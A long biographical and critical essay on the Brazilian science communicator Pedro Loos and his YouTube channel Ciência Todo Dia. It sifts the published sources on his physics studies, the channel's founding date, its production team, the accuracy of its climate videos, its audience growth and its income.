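# Pedro Loos: physics studies, the founding of Ciência Todo Dia and his career in science communication

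## Physics studies and the start of the channel

Pedro Loos is a Brazilian science communicator who created and presents Ciência Todo Dia ("Science Every Day"), a YouTube channel that explains physics, astronomy, other sciences and technology in Portuguese. He studied physics at the Federal University of Santa Catarina (UFSC), a public university in southern Brazil. *Content Creator*, a speaker profile published by the Rio de Janeiro creative-industries conference Rio2C, describes him as a specialist in storytelling and his channel as the largest science channel on Brazilian YouTube, but does not mention his physics background.

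Science communication, or *divulgação científica* in Portuguese, means explaining science to the general public. Colombo, Varela and Müller (2022), in *Ciência audiovisual na rede*, a study of the channel in the Brazilian journal Signos, distinguish it from *disseminação*, in which specialists inform other specialists and must follow the norms of their field. The two differ in their audience, and the medium can be anything. The definition does not depend on the communicator's qualifications. The researchers also point out that Loos is not a journalist, though he borrows interviews and editing techniques from journalism.

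Loos enrolled in a *bacharelado* in physics, the Brazilian undergraduate degree for people heading towards research or professional work. Brazilian universities train schoolteachers through a separate degree, the *licenciatura*.

### Training in physics

Loos opened his first YouTube channel at 14 and devoted it to games and technical tutorials, according to Colombo and colleagues, who sent him a questionnaire by e-mail in April 2021. They add that this early start on YouTube led to his interest in taking a bachelor's degree (bacharelado) in physics.

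The researchers do not explain how making game tutorials led Loos to physics, and the link is not obvious. When they asked why he communicates science through videos, he replied that the idea was to teach and share knowledge, and he mentioned the games channel as the place where he began. He may have developed a taste for explaining things through the tutorials and then found a bigger subject in physics. But the researchers paraphrase this part of his answer rather than quote it, so the connection may come partly from their summary.

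In April 2021 he was an undergraduate in physics at UFSC. Alongside his own channel, he was making video lessons for Khan Academy in Brazil, the local arm of an American non-profit that offers free lessons online. Colombo and colleagues call him a "member" of the organisation, which could mean an employee, a contractor or a volunteer. They don't say when he started or stopped working there, or which subjects he taught.

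It is harder to establish whether he finished the degree. Cabral and Moraes (2025), in *Mudanças climáticas e divulgação científica*, an article about the channel's climate videos in the journal Intersaberes, describe him as an *ex-aluno* (former student) of the UFSC physics course. Brazilians use that word both for graduates and for people who left without a diploma. Cabral and Moraes submitted their article in January 2025, so if they are right, he graduated or left between April 2021 and that date.

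A second description also doesn't establish that Loos graduated. Fonseca, Rocha and Lüdtke write in *Meu cientista favorito, sua importância na formação docente* that he had cared about communicating science "since his *graduação*". In Brazil, *graduação* ordinarily means undergraduate study, and even a first-year student is "in graduação". The abstract doesn't mention a diploma, although Fonseca had read three press interviews with Loos and followed three of his podcast appearances before writing. The omission means little, because the abstract is a short text about a student project.

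Explaining in 2024 why a channel like his should deal with climate change, Loos said that his "background" in physics allowed him to take on the subject, Cabral and Moraes report. This modest wording could describe either a graduate or someone who left in the final year.

The dates do not help much either. Loos says he finished secondary school in 2013. If he had gone straight to university, he would have been in his eighth year by April 2021, on a course that normally takes about four. He may also have enrolled late or taken time out. He told Colombo and colleagues that putting out a video every week required his full-time dedication. That could easily have slowed or ended his studies, but this explanation is impossible to check without knowing when he enrolled. None of these accounts settles the matter, but a UFSC graduation record or a plain statement from Loos would.

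The phrase "trained in physics" needs some care because readers can take it in different ways. There is good evidence that Loos studied physics at university, over a period that included 2021. He may also hold the degree, but that claim lacks support. There is no evidence that he is or was a working physicist, and the published descriptions mention no research post, postgraduate degree or scientific papers. Even a completed bacharelado would not make him a researcher, since a research career in physics usually requires a master's degree or a doctorate, in Brazil as elsewhere.

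People sometimes present science communicators as scientists. Fonseca picked Loos for "My Favourite Scientist", a project in which biology students at the Federal University of Pelotas research a scientist and present the person's life and work. Fonseca and colleagues accurately call him a science communicator when they announce the choice, although the project's title implies that he is a scientist.

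### Why he started

Loos explained why he founded the channel in an interview with V. Coimbra, published on 29 February 2024 by GZH, the online home of the Porto Alegre newspaper Zero Hora. Cabral and Moraes relay his account. Towards the end of secondary school, in 2013, he was watching science videos on YouTube, most of them in English, and noticed that his friends who did not speak the language had no access to them. He called this "a clear language barrier" that limited access to knowledge, and he intended Ciência Todo Dia as a way round it.

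Loos was looking back over more than ten years, and founders tend to tidy up their founding stories, but this one fits what he had said earlier. In his 2021 answers to Colombo and colleagues, he compared Brazilian video-makers with American ones and said he had adapted filming and scripting techniques from the channels he considered the best, so he had evidently studied foreign work closely. The same researchers cite a 2020 interview with the Brazilian news portal UOL in which he said he cared about bringing science to people free of charge. That remark is about money rather than language, but it reflects a similar worry about who gets shut out.

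The story also depends on a gap in Portuguese-language science channels, which was real but probably not total. *Comunicação pública da ciência em plataformas de streaming* (Rigolin, 2025) analyses another Brazilian science channel, Nerdologia, from 2013 to 2020, so at least one Portuguese-language channel was active in the year Loos says he had his idea. He claimed only that most of what he watched was in English, which is consistent with a few Brazilian channels existing.

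### When the channel began

Published accounts date the start of Ciência Todo Dia to 2011, 2012, 2013 or 2016. They disagree partly because "start" can mean opening the YouTube account, having the idea for a science channel, posting the first science video or beginning to publish regularly. These events can be months or years apart and may not happen in that order.

The most reliable early date is when the YouTube account was created. *Ciência Todo Dia YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), a page from vidIQ, a company that sells analytics to video-makers, lists it as 15 December 2012. YouTube generates that date automatically, so it does not depend on anyone's memory. However, it does not establish when Ciência Todo Dia began, because an account can sit empty for years or be used for something else first.

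Loos's own date could still be right if the idea came to him in 2013 and he turned an existing account over to science. The channel description that vidIQ reproduces would suit an account with a less specific original purpose, since it mentions everyday subjects to keep the brain active but never uses the word "science". This is weak evidence, because the name Ciência Todo Dia already contains the word, and nobody has reported what the account was first for. A small slip of memory would explain the discrepancy equally well, since mid-December 2012 and the beginning of 2013 are only weeks apart.

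Cabral and Moraes state, without citing a source, that Loos created the channel in 2011. In the next paragraph they say he conceived it in 2013, and they do not address the conflict. The channel's account did not exist until the end of 2012, so he could not have posted videos to it in 2011. The 2011 date could still be correct if Loos had started on an earlier account and then moved, but there is no sign that he did.

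A mix-up with the games channel seems more likely. Brazilians usually finish secondary school at 17 or 18, so someone who finished at the end of 2013 would have been 14 at some point between 2009 and 2011. That makes 2011 about right, or slightly late, for the channel with the tutorials. A writer who knew roughly how long Loos had been on YouTube might have attached the figure to the wrong channel, but this is a guess. The writer may also just have been careless, since the same passage misspells his surname as "Loss" and gives the channel 1 million views, when vidIQ counted 1.66 billion in May 2025.

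The 2016 date comes from Colombo and colleagues, who write that the channel completed six years on 24 July 2022, which puts its founding on 24 July 2016. One video contradicts this. Cabral and Moraes list a Ciência Todo Dia upload from 15 June 2014, more than two years earlier, with a title about how we know that humans cause global warming. The video is a science explainer, so it cannot be dismissed as a leftover from the games channel.

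In his questionnaire answers, Loos said that he began publishing one video a week in 2017, when he launched a crowdfunding campaign to keep the channel going. The 2016 date therefore does not fit well as the start of regular publication. He may have relaunched the channel in July 2016, but Colombo and colleagues do not mention a relaunch.

There is also reason to distrust the sentence that mentions the anniversary. It gives the channel 324,000 subscribers, but the same article elsewhere gives more than 2 million in 2021, so at least part of the sentence was out of date when the journal printed it. If the "six years" came from the same old notes and someone later changed only the calendar year beside it, the channel would have started closer to the earlier dates. This can't be tested from the article. It also describes the channel as having existed for "more than 5 years" in 2021, which fits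 a 2016 start only in the last months of 2021 and is equally true of a channel that began in 2012 or 2013.

Apart from 2011 and 2016, the dates are consistent. Loos opened the account in December 2012, says he had the idea in 2013, and was posting science videos by 15 June 2014. The climate video may not have been his first, so the first could have appeared at any time in the eighteen months after the account opened. That period is shorter if he is right about 2013, and only about six months if by the end of secondary school he meant the end of the Brazilian school year in December. The first science video most likely dates from 2013 or the first half of 2014, and choosing between them would require its title and date.

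## How the videos are made and who makes them

Most of the evidence about how Loos makes his videos comes from Loos himself. In April 2021, Colombo and colleagues sent him a questionnaire with 18 open questions about his motives, methods and audience, and they also observed the channel during that year. They mention no visit to watch him work and no interview with anyone else, so their article is good evidence of his aims but weaker evidence of how long the work took or why people watched.

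Some of Colombo and colleagues' information also seems to be older than April 2021. They write that Loos was planning a podcast, but the *Sinapse* page on Plex, an American streaming service, lists 27 episodes of the channel's official podcast from 2019. He may have had a second podcast in mind, since he wanted to run this one on the YouTube channel itself. The date they give for the channel's sixth anniversary, July 2022, is harder to explain. Ladeira (2026), in *Inteligência e equívoco*, a study of the channel's storytelling, puts its creation in July 2013, and the user-edited database TheTVDB (2018) lists a first video on 23 July 2013. The sixth anniversary would then have fallen in July 2019, which also suggests that they were using old notes.

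July 2013 is therefore the best-supported start date for Ciência Todo Dia, and it matches the year Loos remembers. Ladeira also lists a video about the death of the Sun from November 2013, so the channel was covering science by then. The old notes also mean that the routine Loos described may mix his habits from 2019 with those from 2021.

### From idea to upload

Loos told the researchers that when he considers a topic, he asks himself whether he can make a video about it that is simple, easy to understand and still intriguing, and whether someone has already made a better one.

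The second question seems slightly at odds with his wish to get round the language barrier. If "someone" included the big English-language channels, the test would rule out much of what he set out to do. He presumably meant videos in Portuguese, but Colombo and colleagues do not clarify this.

The July 2014 video "How Much Does a Cloud Weigh?" is an example of one that passes the first test. As Ladeira summarises it, Loos imagines a cloud one kilometre long, wide and high, with 0.3 grams of water in each cubic metre. The cloud's volume is a billion cubic metres, so the water weighs 300,000 kilograms. Multiplying density by volume is not intriguing in itself, but few people expect something that floats overhead to weigh 300 tonnes.

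Once he has a topic, Loos researches it, writes a script, records himself and edits the video. He put the work at about 40 hours per video, which appears to be an estimate. The figure may leave out the research and writing, because Colombo and colleagues give it in the same sentence as recording and editing.

Loos considers getting people to open a video the hardest part of running a channel, so he puts effort into the title and the thumbnail, the still image people see before they click. He often phrases his titles as questions, such as "Are We Living in a Multiverse?" or "How to Breathe?"

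Loos describes his style as simple and deliberately informal. He combines the vlog, in which a presenter talks to the camera, with documentary elements and explanatory animations. He wants the videos to be quick and full of information, and he thinks their length and their picture and sound quality set them apart from those of other Brazilian science channels.

Ladeira's study provides evidence that does not rely on Loos's description. Ladeira divided the 302 videos posted up to early December 2021 into 15 chronological groups and drew one video at random from each. Twelve of the 15 videos drawn are mainly about nature or physics, including quantum computers, X-rays and storms on Jupiter. The other three are about people and their future.

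In the first group, Ladeira finds that physical things behave like characters. For example, the video on the photoelectric effect explains why light, however bright, knocks electrons out of a metal plate only if its frequency is high enough. Light comes in packets called photons, and an electron absorbs a whole photon or nothing. If the frequency is too low, brighter light only supplies more photons that each have too little energy to free an electron. Ladeira compares the electron to a hero breaking out of confinement.

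The videos about people follow a different pattern, in which humans make a mistake, such as causing global warming, and can correct it through science and better judgement. Ladeira notes that these stories are optimistic. In "Happy 2050", a video from January 2021, the switch to electric power solves global warming.

Some of this may come from Ladeira's method of looking for subjects acting on objects, which would turn up characters in almost any story. Ladeira accepts that the same patterns appear in stories unrelated to science. But the finding fits how Loos presents himself professionally, since Rio2C introduces him as a storyteller before mentioning the channel. Ladeira did not check whether the science in the stories is accurate.

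### Longer videos, more often

At the end of 2017, Loos published a form asking viewers what they thought of the channel. Colombo and colleagues say it led to the main changes he made afterwards, which were to make videos about ten minutes long and release one every week. They do not report how many people answered or the exact questions. People who fill in a channel's survey also tend to be its keenest followers, who are more likely than other viewers to want more content.

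Loos also connected the weekly schedule with his 2017 crowdfunding campaign. The survey and the campaign could both explain it, if viewers asked for more videos and their money gave him time to make them.

Loos may have taken longer to reach one video a week than he remembered, though. TheTVDB lists only 8 videos for 2017, all from August onwards, then 36 for 2018 and 44 for 2019. The list is rough, since its editors filed the channel under science fiction, but they would have to have missed many videos if he started a weekly schedule in 2017. The list also seems to have a gap between October 2016 and August 2017. If the gap is real, Loos was returning from a long break that year as well as speeding up.

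Ten minutes was at most a rough target for the videos' length. The 15 videos in Ladeira's sample average just under 12 minutes, while a 2022 video about covering the Sahara with solar panels lasts five and a half minutes. Loos said he was trying to balance quality and quantity on a platform that, by his account, recommends posting every day.

### From one person to a team

For years Loos wrote the scripts, recorded and edited the videos, and ran the channel's social media accounts alone. In 2021 a friend, Greg de Souza, began helping him write and revise scripts to speed up the work, while Loos continued to record and edit the videos.

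The two had probably worked together before that. Plex lists both as hosts of *Sinapse*, which began in 2019, but does not give the date de Souza joined.

Loos had good reason to want help. TheTVDB lists 40 videos for roughly the first seven months of 2020. At 40 hours each, they would have taken him about 52 hours a week, not counting time spent on the podcast or his degree.

By late 2022, more people shared the work. Cabral and Moraes found credits at the end of the three most recent videos they studied, from November 2022, July 2023 and May 2024. These cover direction, camera and editing, presentation, script, creative direction, art direction and animation, and music. The two older videos, from 2014 and 2019, have no credits, and Cabral and Moraes infer that Loos made them alone. The missing credits are weak evidence by themselves, but they fit with his statement that he worked alone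 until 2021.

The credits do not show how big the team is, because one person can fill several roles and some contributors may be freelancers. Cabral and Moraes list the jobs but not the names. De Souza is the only collaborator named in the published accounts, and it is unclear from them whether he still writes for the channel.

The pace of publication also suggests a larger operation. Ladeira counted 302 videos in December 2021, and Cabral and Moraes counted 544 full-length videos at some point between August 2024 and January 2025. If the two counts cover the same kinds of video, the channel was adding about 80 to 90 a year, which one person could hardly keep up at 40 hours per video.

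Other people had taken over much of the work behind the channel, but viewers would not necessarily notice. Cabral and Moraes describe the format as a spoken monologue by Loos, so he was still the channel's face and voice.

### The climate videos under review

Cabral and Moraes, of the Federal University of Technology – Paraná, examined what the channel's climate videos could offer to science education. They drew on a school of teaching that links science and technology with their effects on society.

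Cabral and Moraes began with 1,066 uploads and excluded the Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, which left the 544. They then searched the titles for terms such as "climate", "global warming", "crisis", "solar panels" and "world", and discarded unrelated results, leaving five videos. They watched each one in full and judged it by criteria for teaching videos that the education researcher L. F. Gomes published in 2009. The table lists the five by date, with what Cabral and Moraes report about references and credits.

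| Video (title in English) | Posted | Length | References | Team credits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How Do We Know That Humans Cause Global Warming? | June 2014 | 5:52 | None | No |
| The Nuclear Waste Crisis | June 2019 | 10:15 | Not reported | No |
| What If We Covered the Sahara with Solar Panels? | November 2022 | 5:30 | Not reported | Yes |
| Can Solar Panels Alone Power Brazil? | July 2023 | 10:14 | An open online encyclopedia and a British foundation's website | Yes |
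| One of the World's Most Important Currents Is Stopping | May 2024 | 11:23 | Not reported | Yes |

The first and last videos were made ten years apart and are noticeably different. In 2014 Loos explained the greenhouse effect in a relaxed, slightly sarcastic tone. He referred to "the intelligent human beings", compared the Earth with Venus and finished by asking what our excuse would be. He showed a graph of atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1950 to 2010 but few other graphics, which Cabral and Moraes think makes it harder to hold a viewer's attention.

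The 2024 video is almost twice as long and more formal. It covers the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north and returns cold water south at depth. Loos explains how its collapse could cool the Northern Hemisphere and help push the Amazon past a point of no return. Animations show how temperature and saltiness affect the current, and he uses the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* as a comparison. The subject is much harder than the greenhouse effect, so the extra length and animation probably help to explain it.

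The title's claim that the current "is stopping" goes further than the science supports. According to Cabral and Moraes's summary, the video itself discusses a possible collapse and how to avoid one. Loos had said that he relies on eye-catching titles to get people to click. Cabral and Moraes instead criticise the title because nobody searching for climate change would find the video from it.

They praise the accessible language, analogies and visuals in all five videos and judge the science to be sound. Their praise for the clarity is easy to accept, but their judgment of the accuracy deserves less weight because they approved at least one explanation that is wrong.

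In the nuclear waste video, Loos says that a reactor gets its energy from the radioactive decay of uranium. Most of a reactor's heat comes from fission, and decay supplies a small part. In fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Loos also attributes the caesium and strontium in the waste to uranium's decay, but they are mostly fragments of the split nuclei. Cabral and Moraes call his account of energy generation scientifically correct and cite a book chapter on climate change in support.

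The mistake does little harm to the video's main point, that some of the waste needs safe storage for a very long time. The half-lives Loos gives, such as 24,000 years for plutonium, are right. But fission is basic to how a reactor works, and a physicist checking the script would probably have caught the error. Loos was still working alone when he made the video.

### References and lesson plans

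Cabral and Moraes have two main criticisms: the videos lack scientific sources, and they offer no structured plan for teaching.

Cabral and Moraes's complaint about sources has less support than their summary suggests, because they give details for only two of the five videos. The 2014 video has no references on screen or in its description. The video on powering Brazil has some, but Cabral and Moraes wanted it to cite scientific journals or an official body such as the Empresa de Pesquisa Energética, Brazil's federal energy planning agency. They do not describe the references for the 2024 video, so their study can't show whether sourcing improved as the team grew.

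The criticism is still fair where it applies. In the Brazil video, Loos concludes that 56,000 square kilometres of solar panels could supply the country if it could store enough energy. That figure depends on assumptions about sunlight, efficiency and demand, and anyone who wants to check it needs the original data. For a viewer who wants to read about solar cells in general, an encyclopedia may be a good source, and easier to follow than a journal article.

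The lack of a lesson plan is a much weaker objection. Gomes wrote the criteria for teaching videos, and a teacher has good reason to check whether a video comes with activities or warns of common errors, but someone watching at home doesn't need either. Rio2C describes the channel as meant for people of any age or educational background, and Cabral and Moraes themselves conclude that it addresses a general audience. They recommend the videos for secondary schools only if the teacher adds context, explanation and exercises.

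The classroom standard is somewhat relevant to Ciência Todo Dia, since Loos says he wants to teach and Colombo and colleagues found that students use the channel to supplement their studies. But it suits his Khan Academy lessons better. For Ciência Todo Dia, it matters most that the science is right and that viewers can check it.

Five videos are also too few to judge the channel by. They make up less than 1% of its full-length videos, and Cabral and Moraes picked them for their subject, whereas most of Ladeira's random sample is about physics and astronomy. Loos may well be more accurate on those subjects because they are closer to what he studied.

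The five videos also leave out some of the channel's climate coverage. "Happy 2050" discusses global warming but has none of the search terms in its title, and the 2024 video about the Atlantic was probably included only because its title contains the word "world". A fairer test would involve taking a random sample like Ladeira's, having specialists check the science and recording the references for every video.

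Loos does not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism, which the journal accepted for publication in September 2025. The channel shows no sign so far of having changed how it lists its sources, though comparing video descriptions from before and after that date would be a better test than his lack of a public reply.

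## Audience, income and present role in Brazil

Mistakes and missing references matter more as Loos's audience grows. Ciência Todo Dia had just over 7 million subscribers in May 2025, about three times as many as in late 2021, though this figure counts the accounts that follow the channel, not the people who watch it.

### Growth since 2021

| Date of count | Subscribers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
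| 2021 | More than 2 million | Colombo and colleagues |
| Late 2021 | More than 2.3 million | O Município, cited by Colombo and colleagues |
| 2024 | 5.69 million | Cabral and Moraes |
| 2024 | About 5.9 million | Fonseca and colleagues |
| 7 May 2025 | 7.01 million | vidIQ |

In 2021, O Município, a newspaper in Loos's hometown of Brusque, Santa Catarina, reported that he had won the Prêmio Influency.me, a prize for online influencers. The ceremony took place after early November, according to the organiser, Influency.me (2021), so the 2.3 million figure probably dates from the last weeks of that year.

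The two 2024 subscriber counts aren't dated to the day, but both fit the later data. vidIQ recorded a gain of about 140,000 subscribers in the 30 days to 7 May 2025. At that rate, the channel would have had 5.69 million subscribers around the end of July 2024, close to when Cabral and Moraes were looking up its videos in mid-August. The channel had gained a little over 100,000 subscribers a month on average from late 2021 to mid-2024, so its growth had sped up somewhat by May 2025.

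By 7 May 2025 the channel's videos had 1.66 billion views, including about 87 million from the previous 30 days. Views vary much more than new subscriptions. The channel had almost twice as many views in the first week of May as in the week beginning 8 April, while new subscriptions rose only slightly. Shorts made up nearly half of the uploads that Cabral and Moraes counted, and the view total seems to include them alongside full-length videos, so a play of a 40-second clip counts as much as a play of a 14-minute explanation.

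Part of this growth may reflect a wider trend. Fontes compared eight Brazilian channels in *Uma comparação das visualizações e inscrições em canais brasileiros de divulgação científica* and found that views and subscriptions for the science channels tripled on average over the years studied. Views of the pseudoscience channels grew fivefold, so fast growth does not show that a channel's content is sound.

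The May 2025 count is now 19 months old. If the channel has kept adding 140,000 subscribers a month, it would have about 9.7 million in December 2026, but growth could easily have slowed. The total on the channel's YouTube page would be more reliable than this projection.

Two figures already mentioned, 324,000 subscribers and 1 million total views, are unusable. Colombo and colleagues label the first "data from 2021", which contradicts their own entries in the table. They pair it with 9 million lifetime views, yet they report that one video, "The Mystery of White Holes", drew 564,567 views in 30 days in early 2022, which would be a remarkable share of that total. Both numbers may well date from around 2019, when the channel actually turned six.

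The 1 million views reported in Cabral and Moraes would amount to fewer than one view for every five of the channel's 5.69 million subscribers. The figure is most likely a slip between *milhão* (million) and *bilhão* (billion), since the true total had reached 1.57 billion by April 2025.

### Is it Brazil's largest science channel?

Rio2C calls Ciência Todo Dia the largest science channel on Brazilian YouTube, in an undated profile that gives no figures. The obvious rival is Manual do Mundo ("Handbook of the World"), which shows experiments and do-it-yourself projects. Iberê Thenório, a journalist and programmer, and his wife Mariana Fulfaro, an occupational therapist, started it in 2008.

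Manual do Mundo had 10 million subscribers in October 2018, when Sesc São Paulo (2018), a Brazilian social and cultural institution, published an interview with the couple. Guinness World Records had certified it that year as the Portuguese-language science and technology channel with the most subscribers. In May 2025, Ciência Todo Dia still had 3 million fewer subscribers than Manual do Mundo had in 2018. It could have been the larger channel only if Manual do Mundo had lost about 30% of its subscribers, which is very unlikely. A current count for Manual do Mundo would show the size of the gap, but the 2018 count is enough to make Rio2C's claim doubtful.

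The claim could still be true if Manual do Mundo isn't a science channel. Its first videos showed people how to sharpen a knife, tie a knot or make toys at home. Thenório told Sesc São Paulo that the couple moved towards science because the experiments attracted more interest. They still don't aim to teach school subjects, and Fulfaro described the channel as "great fun".

A map of Brazilian science channels gives this view some support. In May and June 2023, Lima and Alves (2024), in *Divulgação Científica no âmbito da plataformização*, traced which channels recommend which others, starting from Science Vlogs Brasil, a collective that gives science channels a quality seal. They used software to sort the resulting 2,839 channels into groups of closely linked channels. The software placed Manual do Mundo among entertainment channels, such as those of the comedian Whindersson Nunes and the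 comedy troupe Porta dos Fundos. Ciência Todo Dia was in a group where natural science and biology stood out.

But the groups depend on links between channels, not on the videos' content, so a science channel popular with entertainers could end up among them. Lima and Alves themselves call Manual do Mundo a science communication channel and say that its presence breaks the uniformity of the entertainment group. The press treats it similarly. In August 2026 the news site Bonde covered Thenório's visit to students in the southern city of Londrina under a headline about showing them "the power of science" (Giroto (2026), in *Iberê, do Manual do Mundo, mostra a estudantes de Londrina o poder*).

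If a channel that explains the photoelectric effect counts as science, one that carries out experiments probably should too. Formal categories don't support the claim either. vidIQ lists Ciência Todo Dia under "Education", so a ranking restricted to science and technology channels might omit it.

Ciência Todo Dia may well be the largest Brazilian channel among those where a presenter mainly explains science. It has far more subscribers than the channel of the biologist Paulo Jubilut, who describes his as the country's largest biology channel and had 3.74 million subscribers in August 2025, according to vidIQ's *YouTube Top Charts*. Confirming that it ranks first would require same-day counts for Nerdologia and the other large explainer channels. Under any reasonable definition, though, it is one of Brazil's largest science channels.

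### Crowdfunding, sponsors and a brand

Despite his large audience, Loos did not earn a comfortable income straight away. He told Colombo and colleagues that money was the difficulty he faced, because revenue had not kept up with the channel's growth. YouTube shares advertising money with video-makers according to the ads people watch, so a new subscriber who rarely watches brings in almost nothing. Loos also described his equipment and set-up as basic.

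In 2017 he asked viewers to help pay for the channel through crowdfunding. In return, supporters got their own Facebook group, where he talked to them. Colombo and colleagues don't report how much the campaign raised or how long it lasted, so it is unclear whether viewers' money paid for most of the work or only supplemented advertising income.

Loos seems to have found other sources of income since then. Favikon, a company that helps marketers find and assess online creators, says he often publishes sponsored posts and has worked with Listerine, Samsung and Banco do Brasil, a large state-controlled bank. Its profile gives no dates, payments or examples, and doesn't specify whether the advertising appeared in the YouTube videos or on his other accounts.

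Favikon also calls him chief executive of "@use.loos" but does not explain what the business sells. A clothing brand is a reasonable guess, since *use* can mean "wear" in Portuguese and Brazilian clothing labels often put it in their account names. Favikon's profile is the only source here for both the brand and the sponsorships. The sponsorships would be easy to confirm from his posts, since Brazilian advertising rules require creators to label paid content.

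Sponsorship is normal for a channel of this size, and it can pay for better research and animation. It also creates a conflict of interest when the sponsor makes claims about its product that science can test, as a mouthwash company does. There is no evidence that a sponsor has influenced what Loos says about science, but a viewer would still want to know which videos were sponsored.

vidIQ also publishes an estimate of the channel's earnings, which was between $428,500 and $1.3 million for the 30 days to 7 May 2025. This should not be read as his income. The daily figures show that vidIQ simply multiplied views by a fixed rate, from about $4.95 to $14.83 per thousand. For Jubilut's channel, it used rates of about $1.73 to $5.20. If it had applied those to Loos, the estimate would have started at about $150,000.

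It isn't clear why two Brazilian educational channels should have such different rates. A single rate also doesn't account for Shorts usually earning much less per view than long videos. Even a correct figure would be revenue before tax and team costs, and it would exclude sponsorship. The channel probably earns far more than it did in 2017, but the amount is unknown.

### The 2021 prize

Ciência Todo Dia won the engagement trophy for knowledge, science and education at the 2021 Prêmio Influency.me, an influencer-marketing industry award nicknamed the "Oscar of digital influence". At the ceremony in São Paulo, Influency.me gave two trophies in each of 15 categories, one for the most votes and one for the highest engagement. Felipe Castanhari, who presents Canal Nostalgia, won the trophy for votes in the same category.

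Engagement usually means how often people like, comment on or share content, relative to audience size. The award is decent evidence that Loos's viewers were unusually active among the audiences of the roughly 100 creators the organiser had invited. Nobody judged the videos' accuracy. The organiser also gave two trophies per category for the first time that year, and under the old system only one of the two men would have won.

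### Privilege and other science channels

In August 2020, Entre Likes, an interview series on the news portal UOL, published a conversation with Loos under the title "I use my privileges to boost the ecosystem of science channels". Colombo and colleagues cite the interview but mention only his concern with free access to science. It is unclear from the title alone which privileges he meant or what he did for the other channels. He may have been thinking of his social background, or of the subscribers and contacts he already had.

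Lima and Alves argue that recommendations between members of Science Vlogs Brasil increase their reach and partly offset the effects of YouTube's algorithm. They found that Loos's channel, Ciência Todo Dia, was among those that others recommended most, but they do not report which channels it recommended.

Research on who gets attention in Brazilian science videos gives some context for the word "privileges", although it is not about Loos. Damasceno Junior, Medeiros and Massarani studied 134 videos from 77 channels for *Identidade como capital*, a 2026 article in the journal JCOM América Latina. They drew 1,000 videos at random from 27,781 search results for "science" or "scientist" and kept the relevant ones that ran 11 to 36 minutes. They classified the 228 people who spoke in these videos by apparent gender, race and age.

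Of the speakers, 61% were men and 79% were white. The imbalance was far greater among the 43 people classed as science communicators, of whom 40 were men, one was a woman and none were Black.

To measure engagement, the researchers added likes and dislikes to twice the number of comments and divided the total by views. Engagement averaged 10% for white speakers and 4% for Black speakers. Speakers under 29 averaged 15%, and those over 50 averaged 8%. Both differences were statistically significant but small. The racial comparison relies on only ten Black speakers, and the researchers judged race from appearance, whereas the Brazilian census asks people to identify their own race.

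Engagement is an imperfect measure of how warmly viewers receive a creator, because hostile comments count as much as friendly ones. Damasceno Junior and colleagues raise the possibility that such comments contribute to women's higher average engagement, which was 11% against 9% for men. Still, the results suggest that some newcomers to science communication start at a disadvantage. An established creator who wanted to "boost the ecosystem" could help by sending viewers to people who struggle to get noticed.

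The study also found that speakers who mentioned a link to a university or other institution had slightly lower engagement (8%) than those who did not (10%). The gap may mean little, but it gives no reason to think science communicators need an academic post to hold an audience.

### Climate and the United Nations

In September 2024 Loos went to the United Nations for the Summit of the Future, a meeting of governments on international cooperation. Cabral and Moraes report the visit but do not say whether he had an official role or who invited him.

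He said that he felt "a greater sense of purpose", especially for talking about climate change. He argued that positive change in the coming years would require communicators who could talk to everyone, including people who think that humans are not causing global warming. He was trying to reach as many people as possible.

He had been making that case since June 2014, when he released a video on how we know that humans are responsible. His potential reach was much greater in 2024. Besides his YouTube audience, he had 1.9 million followers on Instagram and 1.8 million on TikTok, though many of them were presumably the same people.

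A general science channel may help reach people who doubt human-caused warming, because someone who watches a video about black holes might also watch one about the climate. But people who subscribe to a science channel probably trust scientists more than average. No published study has measured how many of Loos's viewers have these doubts, or whether his videos change their minds. A survey of viewers before and after a climate video would be a first step.

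### Podcasts and current work

Favikon lists Loos as a presenter of *Sinapse*, a podcast that began in 2019, and so do Cabral and Moraes. Neither source gives the date of the latest episode.

His connection with another podcast, *Astronomia em Meia Hora* ("Astronomy in Half an Hour"), is less clear. PodcastAI's *Apple Podcasts*, an undated copy of Apple's science chart for Brazil, ranks it 24th and lists Ciência Todo Dia as its publisher. The same chart includes biology and geography podcasts with matching titles from a publisher called Educação em Meia Hora. The astronomy podcast may have started as part of that series and later moved to Loos's channel, or the two publishers may be partners. The chart does not name a presenter, so it does not show that Loos hosts the podcast.

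He has also been interviewed on the podcasts *Inteligência Ltda.*, *Vênus Podcast* and *Ciência sem Fim*, the last of which topped that Apple chart, according to Fonseca and colleagues. Rio2C listed him as a "content creator" speaking at a summit on the creator economy, the business of making a living from online content.

That job still centred on YouTube in May 2025, when vidIQ reported that the channel uploaded 1.25 videos a week, averaging about 14 minutes each. Loos had also told Colombo and colleagues that he planned a documentary on the channel. It is unclear whether he made it.
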